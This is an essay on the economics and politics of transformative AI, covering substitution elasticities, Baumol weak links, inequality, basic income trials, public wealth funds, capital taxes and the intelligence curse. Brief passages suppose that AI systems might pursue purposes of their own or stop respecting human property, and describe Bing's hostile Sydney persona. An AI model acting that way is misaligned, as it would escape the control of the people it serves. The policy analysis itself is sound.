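Proportions are rarely so rigid. A cleverer design might need fewer bricks or fewer hours on site, so extra thinking can replace some building work. How easily it can do so is the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is zero when proportions are fixed. If the supply of cognitive work grows by a factor $m$ and the supply of everything else stays the same, a standard formula gives the growth in output as

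$$\frac{Y_1}{Y_0}=\left[s\,m^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}+(1-s)\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

When $\sigma=1$, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, the formula becomes $m^{s}$. The table shows the results when cognitive work initially makes up half of all costs.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 1,000 times the cognitive work | Output with 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 1.35 times |
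| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 6 times | 7.8 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | 96 times | 42,000 times |

Output has a ceiling only if the elasticity is below one, in which case further cognitive work adds little or nothing after the first thousandfold increase. Two economists who agree about how good AI will become could therefore still disagree by a factor of thousands about how rich it will make people.

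### Why economists disagree

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, used Baumol's cost disease to argue for a ceiling on growth. As an industry becomes more productive, its products get cheaper and it often shrinks as a share of the economy, as farming did. Spending moves to industries where productivity rises more slowly, so growth comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

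Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. People still have to decide what to calculate, which is the kind of step he calls a weak link. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarizes his work, notes that average American income has kept growing at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet.

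Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate what AI would add to output if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below one. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. They put all cognitive labour at a third of the economy. Making it infinitely productive would raise output by only about 19 percent at their preferred elasticity of 0.3 and by 50 percent at 0.5, but would more than triple it at 0.75.

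These figures describe what would happen if machines crossed the threshold in cognitive work and nothing else changed, so they leave out the second step in the case for abundance, in which cheaper cognitive work speeds up invention. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In that second case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

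The simulations depend on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in the past, a step they call "heroic." In their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is twice the true rate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner than Jones expects, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the disagreement to weak links. The history of computers is strong evidence that weak links matter while machines are tools that people use, but weaker evidence that they will still matter once machines can take over the remaining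 tasks, including deciding what to calculate.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that checking is the last weak link, and that even if AI does 99 percent of the work, the essential 1 percent of human oversight prevents an economic singularity. But growth could still be enormous without being infinite. If production needs oversight and other work in fixed proportions, making 99 percent of costs free could multiply output by a hundred, provided the people who did the other work could all become checkers.

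*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. It found that experts disagree much more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow 2.5 percent a year. If AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks, experts expected growth of about 4 percent, which is fast but far from explosive.

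People can also gain a lot while total output grows slowly. Coey (2025) argues that living standards could rise substantially in the industries AI transforms even while cost disease slows overall growth. Health may be the most important case. Conversable Economist suggests that AI research might give people alive today several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more to them than extra income.

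### Signs of a boom in 2026

The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus tested whether an economic singularity was approaching. His simulation, described in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between labour and information capital such as computers. The technology improves at a constant 10 percent a year, but growth keeps accelerating because information capital increasingly replaces labour. Nordhaus derived six predictions from such models, and the data contradicted four of them. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, he concluded that no singularity was likely before 2100. Productivity growth should have been speeding up but was slowing, and capital's share of income should have been heading towards 100 percent.

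Nordhaus did this work before ChatGPT, and the newer data are mixed. Employees' share of American income has fallen to a record low, as his model predicts, but capital is still far from taking all income. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), close to the 4.2 percent at which Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario begins. But one quarter is a short time, and Axios attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and investment driven by AI infrastructure construction. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not it later makes anyone more productive.

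Productivity is the better test because its growth limits how fast material living standards can rise, as Syverson explains in *Understanding AI and Productivity*. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, so the singularity that several company heads announced in 2026 had not yet shown up in the productivity figures.

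A delay is normal for a technology of this kind. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) recounts the usual pattern, which Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call a "J-curve". Companies first spend heavily on reorganising work, though the statistics don't count much of that spending as investment, and the measured gains come later. This pattern may well explain the figures for 2026, but that will be much harder to believe if productivity growth is still about 2 percent after several more years of heavy use.

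### Energy, land and rank

Energy is the most obvious limit on how much cognitive work AI can do. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates computing capacity by multiplying the world's power supply by the share that goes to computing and by the efficiency of the chips. In 2024, data centres used about 0.24 percent of the world's primary energy. On Sharma's central figures, using 1 percent entirely for AI would run about as many operations as 20 million human brains, give or take a factor of ten.

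Sharma concludes that physical capacity is not the binding limit, because the world's whole energy supply could support about two billion brain-equivalents. This holds only if computing can take a large share of that supply or chips become much more efficient. But counting operations may greatly understate what AI can do. Judging by the text that models produce, OpenAI alone may already have enough chips to match 20 million researchers. With estimates this far apart, nobody can say when energy would run short. Altman regards energy as the binding constraint on building chips, according to the description of the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

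AI can't create land or minerals either, though it could help people find new ores, recycle more and build taller. How much this matters to a family depends on its budget. If a family spends $40 of every $100 on things AI makes 90 percent cheaper, $30 on rent and $30 on things whose prices don't change, the same purchases now cost $64. If richer neighbours bid rents up by half, the total rises to $79, and most of the remaining saving depends on the family keeping the same pay.

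Some things stay scarce however much machines produce, because people value them for being better than what others have. The economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). They include places at the most admired university and the best view in a city. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income"* jokes that Musk's plan would let everyone live the good life in a penthouse. Robots could build many apartments as large and well furnished as a penthouse, but each building has only one top floor. If everyone's income rises tenfold, the price of the top floor can rise tenfold too, leaving the same people living there.

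Abundance can therefore end hunger and make good medicine cheap without ending competition over rank. That would still be an enormous improvement for people who are poor today.

### What people would do all day

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would give life meaning if technology had solved every practical problem. He distinguishes two kinds of human redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work and people fill their time with hobbies, exercise and raising children. In deep redundancy, many of those activities lose their practical point too. For example, a pill could keep people fitter than running does, and a robot might look after a child better than the parents can.

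Bostrom doesn't think this would make life empty. People could still enjoy pleasure and rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also keep up traditions that require a person to take part, or set themselves artificial goals, as people do in games such as golf, where players want to get the ball in the hole themselves even if a machine would be quicker.

Amodei similarly writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and that this doesn't seem to bother them much. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people could still spend years on a difficult project even if an AI could do it better. His argument is less convincing for people who lost a job they were proud of than for people who chose to stop working.

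Amodei finds the economic problem harder than the problem of meaning. He expects that AI will eventually become so capable and cheap that comparative advantage no longer keeps people employed, and that today's economic arrangements will then stop making sense. He writes that a large universal basic income might be part of the answer, but probably only a small part.

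## Who would own what the machines produce

An economy could produce ten times as much as today's and still leave some people with nothing to live on. Most families depend on wages. If machines push labour's share of income close to zero, nearly all income will go to whoever owns the chips, robots, AI models, power stations and land. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel note that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

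Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same return, the American income figure would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect even greater inequality, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly modest houses that don't help build or run machines.

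Owning hardware may eventually pay better than owning software. A company can copy a trained model onto another chip at almost no cost, but someone has to build every chip and robot. Jakub Growiec and two fellow economists conclude in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that once AI can do all essential tasks, software will be plentiful and physical capital will earn nearly all income. Software owners might do very well before then. The conclusion assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes, which might not hold if one company stayed far ahead of its rivals. That company might keep a large share of income for much longer.

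### Why fortunes could keep growing apart

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Hammers are useless without people to swing them, so as capital accumulated, the return on each hammer fell and wages rose. Machines that need no workers would remove this correction, and inequality would then grow as Piketty described.

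Suppose two people each own $1 million of shares in an automated economy where capital earns 20 percent a year. The first reinvests nine-tenths of the income and the second reinvests half, so their fortunes grow by 18 and 10 percent a year. After thirty years the first has $143 million and the second has $17 million. If capital earned 5 percent, they would have $3.7 million and $2.1 million, a much smaller gap. A third person who starts with no shares and earns no wage has nothing to reinvest.

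So far, talented people without money have been able to catch up by starting companies. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had better funding for most of its history, but SpaceX overtook it. If anyone with enough chips could run a thousand copies of the best engineer, money would buy results far more reliably, and investors would need gifted founders less.

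Poor countries would also find it harder to catch up. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, by importing equipment that made their plentiful labour more productive. Investors would no longer need that labour. Oil or minerals could help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share of income can rise a long way without reaching 100 percent. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, labour's share falls to zero only if capital grows without limit. Savers will keep adding capital only while

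$$A > \delta + \rho$$

where $A$ is what another dollar of capital produces in a year, $\delta$ is the fraction of its value lost each year, and $\rho$ is the return savers want for waiting. Fast progress makes last year's chips obsolete, so Albrecht thinks $\delta$ could be 30 percent. With $\rho$ at 3 percent, capital would have to produce more than 33 percent a year, however much of it there already was. Otherwise its share might stop at 70 percent or so.

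That condition is hard to meet, though the progress that makes old chips obsolete also makes new computing power cheaper to build. Even if capital's share stopped at 70 percent, labour would get only about half its usual share.

### Competition, pensions and a small tax

Competition could force AI companies to pass most of the gains on to customers through lower prices. But Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, distinguish the normal return, which is what it takes to attract an investment, from rents, which are returns above that level. Competition removes rents but can't remove the normal return, because nobody would build data centres without it. AI services would therefore be cheap, but people without capital would still need an income to buy them.

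Ownership also extends beyond a few billionaires. About 58 percent of Americans own some shares, many of them through pension plans, and small holdings could become valuable. A $60,000 account that pays 4 percent a year brings in $2,400, which would become $24,000 if AI multiplied the payout by ten.

But the other 42 percent own no shares, and small savers usually can't invest directly in private start-ups, where much of the new AI wealth is. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Pensions also come from saved wages, so people who never earn a wage won't build up a pension unless somebody gives them shares.

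A tax could support everyone, and the rate needed falls quickly as output grows. The United States produces roughly $30 trillion a year and has about 340 million people, so paying each person $20,000 a year would cost $6.8 trillion.

| Output compared with today | Share of output needed |
|---|---|
| The same | 23% |
| 1.5 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.3% |
| 32 times | 0.7% |

Jones and Tonetti estimate that unlimited cognitive work would raise output to 1.5 times its current level at an elasticity of 0.5. The tax would become very small only if physical production also grew enormously, which could take a long time. Output takes 59 years to grow tenfold at 4 percent a year, the rate experts expect if AI becomes very capable, and almost 13 years even at 20 percent. Wages could collapse much sooner, and governments would then lose the taxes they collect on them.

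Such a payment would be harder to fund worldwide. Paying $20,000 to each of eight billion people would cost more than the world's output today, roughly $115 trillion. If output grew tenfold, the payments would take about 14 percent of it. Countries with most of the machines would have to agree to support people elsewhere.

### Cash payments and what the trials found

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. In June 2026 Amodei said governments might need to fund one by taxing AI companies or raising capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks growth would come easily, so the main challenge would be sharing its benefits.

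Giving everyone the same amount doesn't change the dollar gap between rich and poor, so the effect on inequality depends on who pays for it. A fixed payment also shrinks relative to a growing economy. A payment of $12,000 is about 14 percent of American output per person today, but would be only 1.4 percent if output per person rose tenfold. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour tying the payment to income from capital. They expect the owners of capital to lobby for slower increases, and a government could also stop the payments entirely.

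Alaska has come closest to a permanent basic income. The state invests part of its oil revenue and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states. They found no effect on the share of people in work, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely explanation is that residents spend much of the money locally, creating jobs that offset any work people give up.

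*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes, Bartik and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial of much larger payments, which Altman helped fund. For three years, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50. Compared with that group, the people on $1,000 were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market, worked about 1.3 hours a week less, and had incomes about $1,500 a year lower, not counting the payments. They used the extra time mostly for leisure and didn't end up in better jobs.

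Both studies mainly tested whether cash makes people work less. Working less matters now because others have to produce what the recipients stop producing, but it would hardly matter if machines did the work. Neither study can show how people would live with no wage to fall back on. The recipients in Texas and Illinois knew the money would stop after three years, and there were too few of them to push up rents. Alaskans can expect a dividend every year, but it is far too small to live on.

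### Shares in the machines

Universal basic capital would give people a share of the machines' income by making them part owners. A public wealth fund can hold the shares on everyone's behalf. On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest American AI companies through a one-time tax. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Alaska pays its residents about the same. Paying each person $20,000 at the same rate would require a $136 trillion fund, about nineteen times the size of Sanders's.

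Sanders's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. The government would have put in no money of its own, but the fund would shrink, and in time the dividend would too.

Giving the public a stake in AI companies has wide support. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a survey in which that share of respondents favoured making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* reports that OpenAI has also called for a public wealth fund. According to Tom's Hardware, Vice President JD Vance says President Trump supports giving the public a stake.

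Zuckerman (2026) suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want such a fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. The point about regulation is plausible, because a government that relied on AI dividends would lose money whenever it restricted the companies that paid them.

Shares have an advantage over a fixed payment because nobody knows how much AI will transform the economy. Korinek and Lockwood point out that shares pay little if AI stalls and a lot if it takes off, which is when people would most need the money. A large public fund could also buy into private companies that are closed to small savers.

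Growiec and colleagues warn that universal basic capital keeps inequality down only if people can't sell their shares or accumulate other people's. Families in debt would probably sell first, and ownership would become concentrated again. A fund that holds shares in companies that only develop models could also do poorly if income shifts from software to hardware.

### What governments could tax

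As long as people still buy most of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on a consumption tax, because a constant rate doesn't discourage saving. A tax on AI tokens would work the same way if only final customers paid it, but it would make production more expensive if businesses paid it too. A tax on owning chips or robots would discourage companies from building them.

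A consumption tax fails if most output never reaches consumers. A few owners who already have everything they want might reinvest nearly all their income, or AI systems might use it for purposes of their own. Governments would then have to tax capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a tree, where cutting more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax on the machines' capital is

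$$\tau = 1-\beta$$

where $\beta$ is how much people value consumption next year compared with the same consumption now. If $\beta$ is 0.96, the tax is 4 percent. That sounds small, but it applies to all the capital as well as the year's gain. If $100 of machines grows to $120 in a year, the tax is $4.80, almost a quarter of the gain. If people are less willing to wait for higher consumption later, the best rate at that speed of growth is about 11 percent.

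Owners can avoid a national tax on capital by investing elsewhere, and fast growth makes this easier. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital after about a decade at a 5 percent return, but in less than a year at 100 percent. Trammell and Patel want countries to agree on a common tax but expect this to be difficult, because a tax haven that attracted enough machines could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

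Albrecht argues that even a worldwide tax could hurt workers. If savers insist on earning 4 percent after tax, a 20 percent tax means capital has to earn 5 percent before tax. Companies then invest less, workers have less equipment and wages fall. If savers will never accept a lower return, workers eventually lose more in wages than the tax raises, so even paying them all the revenue would not make up the loss. This is a serious objection as long as most people depend on wages, but after that the main drawback of the tax is slower growth.

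Land can't move abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. But the tax can't exceed what the land earns. If natural resources earn 5 percent of American income, taxing all of that would raise about $4,400 a person today. After a tenfold rise in output, it would raise $44,000 if the share stayed the same. That would be enough to live on, though the gap between the owners of machines and everyone else could still keep growing.

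Growiec and colleagues also discuss a plan from the AI Futures Project in which governments limit the number of chips and robots, sell permits to build them and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would find the permits harder to evade than a profit tax because they would have to pay before building anything. The table shows the lasting effects of these policies in Growiec and colleagues' model if governments pay out all the revenue equally.

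| Policy | Gap in ownership | Gap in income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Narrower | Narrower |
| Tax on capital or compute | Unchanged | Narrower |
| Permits for chips and robots | Unchanged | Narrower |
| Tax on energy or land | Unchanged | Somewhat narrower |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Somewhat narrower |
| Tax on AI services or tokens | Unchanged | Unchanged |

In the model, each policy has effects in the same direction whether machines can do all essential tasks or only some, but the need for the policies differs. If some essential tasks still require people, labour keeps a stable share of income, and inequality rises for a while and then falls back even without new policies. If machines can do them all, policies that reach capital matter most. A token tax helps at first, while income from software is high, but its effect then fades. If AI systems came to own capital,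 taxes on human owners would cover a shrinking share of the economy. None of the policies would work if those systems stopped respecting human property.

### Free access to AI

Governments could also give people access to AI itself. OpenAI calls the proposals in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) "early and exploratory". The Decoder reports that one is to treat access to AI as fundamental to taking part in the economy, like literacy or electricity. According to Tech Policy Press, a California bill, SB 1047, would have created a public computing cluster for start-ups, researchers and community groups, but OpenAI successfully lobbied the governor to veto it. The company may have objected mainly to a state regulating AI.

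Free access would save people money on tuition, legal advice and much of medicine. It could also help them earn a living until machines crossed the threshold. After that, nobody would pay them for answers that everyone could get free, so they would need another source of income for rent and food.

An allowance of computing power that people could rent out to companies would be more useful, because it would give them an income. It would then be much like a share in the machines and have the same weakness, which is that anyone free to sell it permanently might do so in a bad year and lose the income.

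## Why people without economic leverage might lose political power

Taxing the owners of machines, or giving everyone shares in them, works only as long as governments are willing to do it. So far governments have had practical reasons to look after ordinary people, who pay taxes, do the work and fight the wars. If machines generate the taxable income, do the work and guard the borders, those reasons weaken. A country could then drift towards authoritarian rule without anyone planning it, because its leaders would risk a little less each year by ignoring citizens. A small group might also seize power deliberately.

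*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments' need for people has done much to shape modern politics. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) takes an ancient example from work by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot riders could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Ironworking later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Cheap autonomous drones could reverse that change if they let a government win battles without many soldiers.

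### What a strike costs the rulers

Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, of which its workers produce 60. They threaten a year-long general strike unless the rulers grant them something worth 20 units, such as better pensions. The rulers would lose 60 units in a strike but only 20 by conceding, so they do better to concede. If machines instead produce 95 units and workers produce 5, the rulers would lose only 5 units in a strike, so they do better to refuse.

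This understates how much leverage workers have today. Most machines need people to operate them, so a strike can stop much more than the workers' own share of output. For the same reason, a small group could keep a lot of leverage in a mostly automated economy. If the last 5 units include the work that keeps power stations running, a strike might still deprive the rulers of nearly everything. Some of those jobs are physical, so this leverage could last even after machines outperform people at every cognitive task.

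If economic growth raises output to 1,000 and workers still produce 5 percent of it, a strike costs 50, so the rulers would again do better to concede 20. But they will refuse if the workers' demand has also grown tenfold, to 200. People in a very rich economy might therefore keep enough leverage to secure a modest living, but not a constant share of the wealth.

### Why elites gave poor people the vote

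*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) presents the best-known model of this kind of bargain. In the model, the threat of revolution led rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe to give votes to people who would then tax them. When the British prime minister Earl Grey introduced electoral reform in 1831, he said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". He opposed universal suffrage but wanted to avoid a revolution.

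The elite could have offered money instead, but it could have stopped paying once the danger had passed. Giving poor people the vote was a more credible promise because it let them set the taxes themselves.

Suppose a poor family has 40 units a year, and the highest tax the rich could bear would add 24. After a revolution, which destroys part of the country's wealth, the family would have 56. People can't revolt at any time, because it may take a recession or a lost war to bring them together. The rich pay only in years when a revolt is possible. If $q$ is the share of such years, the family's long-run average income is

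$$40+24q$$

If revolt is possible one year in four, the average is 46, less than the 56 a revolution would bring, so the elite has to offer the vote, which is worth 64 every year. If revolt is possible three years in four, the average is 58, and payments are enough to prevent a revolution. The elite therefore extends the vote when the threat of revolt is rare, but can rely on welfare payments alone when it is frequent.

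This odd result fits nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck created a welfare state but not a real democracy. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) notes that he even banned the socialist party whose supporters he was trying to win over.

Other evidence supports the theory. British taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867, when many working-class men got the vote, to almost 19 percent by 1927. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2011) tested the theory on Europe between 1820 and 1938 and, according to *Crisis without Collapse*, found that extensions of the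 vote coincided with signs of a revolutionary threat.

British women won the vote without such a threat. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this mostly to changing social values, and add that women's suffrage had little effect on redistribution from rich to poor. Changing values can evidently win people rights, at least when those rights take little from the powerful.

Automation would make revolution more rewarding, because whoever seized the machines would get nearly all the country's income. But if machines also did the policing, revolt might never be possible. In the example, $q$ would then be zero, and the family would be back to 40 units. If those units were wages, it could lose them to automation too. The threat of revolt therefore depends more on whether people still staff the army and police than on how much of the economy's output they produce.

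### AI income and oil income

Drago and Laine compare AI to oil. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its people's work. Many such states have poor and badly governed populations, a pattern called the resource curse. Drago and Laine call the AI version the intelligence curse.

One argument is that governments and companies look after people because people bring in money, as taxpayers or employees, and can affect who stays in power. Once machines bring in the money, the first reason disappears. For example, a government that collects no tax from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools, even if many parents still want human teachers.

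Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of it in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to supply similar shares elsewhere, that would suggest the curse had begun. They expect it to be stronger than the oil version because AI won't run out and could also replace soldiers and officials, whom oil-rich rulers still need.

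Oil wealth can have very different results, though. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources, and each had the same autocrat throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog found that credible threats of revolt pushed autocrats such as Oman's sultan to build welfare states, much as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts.

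*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI tokens, therefore exaggerates when it lists Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Drago and Laine still doubt that Oman is a useful model for an autocracy with advanced AI, because the rulers of such a state could later withdraw the benefits and might be able to detect and defeat any revolt.

Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and to spread it widely. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* also proposes making AI available to everyone. Both measures would preserve people's leverage only until machines worked better without human help.

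### Whether oil really hinders democracy

Ross (2013) reviews the evidence in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some types of corruption. Haber and Menaldo (2011) had found no resource curse in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They used data from 1800 to 2006 and compared each country with itself over time, so that lasting differences between countries would not distort the result. They also examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources and judged that at most eight might have been cursed.

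Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts, and the money began to go to rulers. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as those with it.

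Many of the 53 countries Haber and Menaldo studied had become more democratic, but Andersen and Ross point out that countries without oil had moved further in the same period. Their explanation is convincing because it accounts for both sets of results. The end of the Cold War may still explain some of the difference, since it helped bring democracy to many countries with little oil.

If this explanation is right, it matters whether governments or companies receive the income from AI. A large AI tax or public fund would protect people from poverty, but it would also give governments income that didn't depend on people's work. A fixed rule that sent the money straight to citizens would leave rulers less to spend on staying in power. *Position* recommends introducing token taxes before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. Introducing them early would help only if later governments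 found the law hard to repeal.

The oil studies mostly show that dictatorships with oil are less likely to become democracies. They are much weaker evidence that an established democracy would collapse if it became rich from AI. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already quite democratic did not.

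Norway is the best-known example. Its oil fund is worth over $300,000 per person, and the country remains one of the most democratic in the world. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden points out that when Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an effective bureaucracy, little corruption and a critical press. But Norway still depends on its people's work. About 70 percent of government revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff the police and army. Norway's experience is good evidence that a democracy can handle a large outside income, but it doesn't show whether democracy would survive if people were no longer needed at all.

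### How the economy, culture and the state could weaken one another

Kulveit and colleagues call their version of the slow route gradual disempowerment. They point out that people influence institutions deliberately, such as by voting or boycotting a company, and also because institutions can't run without them. They think the second kind of influence may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

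The argument starts with the economy. Companies that replace people with cheaper machines can undercut companies that don't, so even reluctant managers have to do the same. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the United States, which gives companies a strong reason to make what people want. As wages fall, ordinary people have less to spend, and companies produce more for the owners of machines, or for the machines' own operations. AI systems may also make many investment decisions too quickly for anyone to check. People could still be getting richer at this stage while losing influence. In the worst case, machines would also outbid them for land and energy.

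The second part of the argument concerns culture. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which put a rough limit on the harm it could do. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of what people read, that limit might no longer hold.

As evidence of a change in how culture works, Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its outbursts, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models would then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and one chatbot character is thin evidence for such a change, which is the most speculative part of their argument.

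Third, the state depends on people to write, interpret and enforce the law, as well as to pay taxes and serve as soldiers. Politicians might increasingly ask AI what laws to pass and how to word them, until few people could understand the laws. Elections would continue but have less effect on what the state does.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power can influence both government and public opinion, so neither may be a reliable check on the economy. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape policy and public attitudes. AI companies could similarly lobby against limits on automation and pay for campaigns to make it popular. A government that depended on their taxes and feared falling behind other countries would find it hard to refuse them. Voters who might otherwise have objected could be getting their news from the companies' products.

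Solving the problem in one part of society can also move it to another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they depend on the state. If it regulates AI content to protect public debate, it gains power over what people read. Giving voters more direct control over the state makes it more vulnerable to anyone who can manipulate public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that these pressures exist, but they don't measure them, so nobody can say how fast people would lose influence or whether opposing pressures would be stronger.

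### Pensioners, voters and courts

Pensioners are a counterexample, because their votes seem to be enough to give them political power without economic leverage. They no longer work and could disrupt very little by striking, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions.

Pensioners have political power without working, but they live among workers who expect to retire one day and who might have to support their own parents if there were no pensions. Those workers pay for the pensions and run the offices that send them out. They could also bring the country to a halt if a government cancelled elections. Pensioners therefore show that people who don't work can have political power in a country where many others do, but there has not yet been a country where almost no one works.

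A more general objection is that votes and legal rights don't depend on what a person produces. An unemployed citizen's vote counts as much as an engineer's, and courts can protect the rights of both. If most people lost their wages, they would have a strong reason to vote for a share of the income that machines generate. A public AI fund already has wide support among Americans.

This is a strong objection as long as officials obey election results and court rulings. Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that no one can withdraw the vote once people have it, but elites have sometimes done so. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848. New restrictions took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon staged a coup the following year. Their paper *A Theory of Political Transitions* also notes that many military coups in Latin America were meant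 to reduce redistribution.

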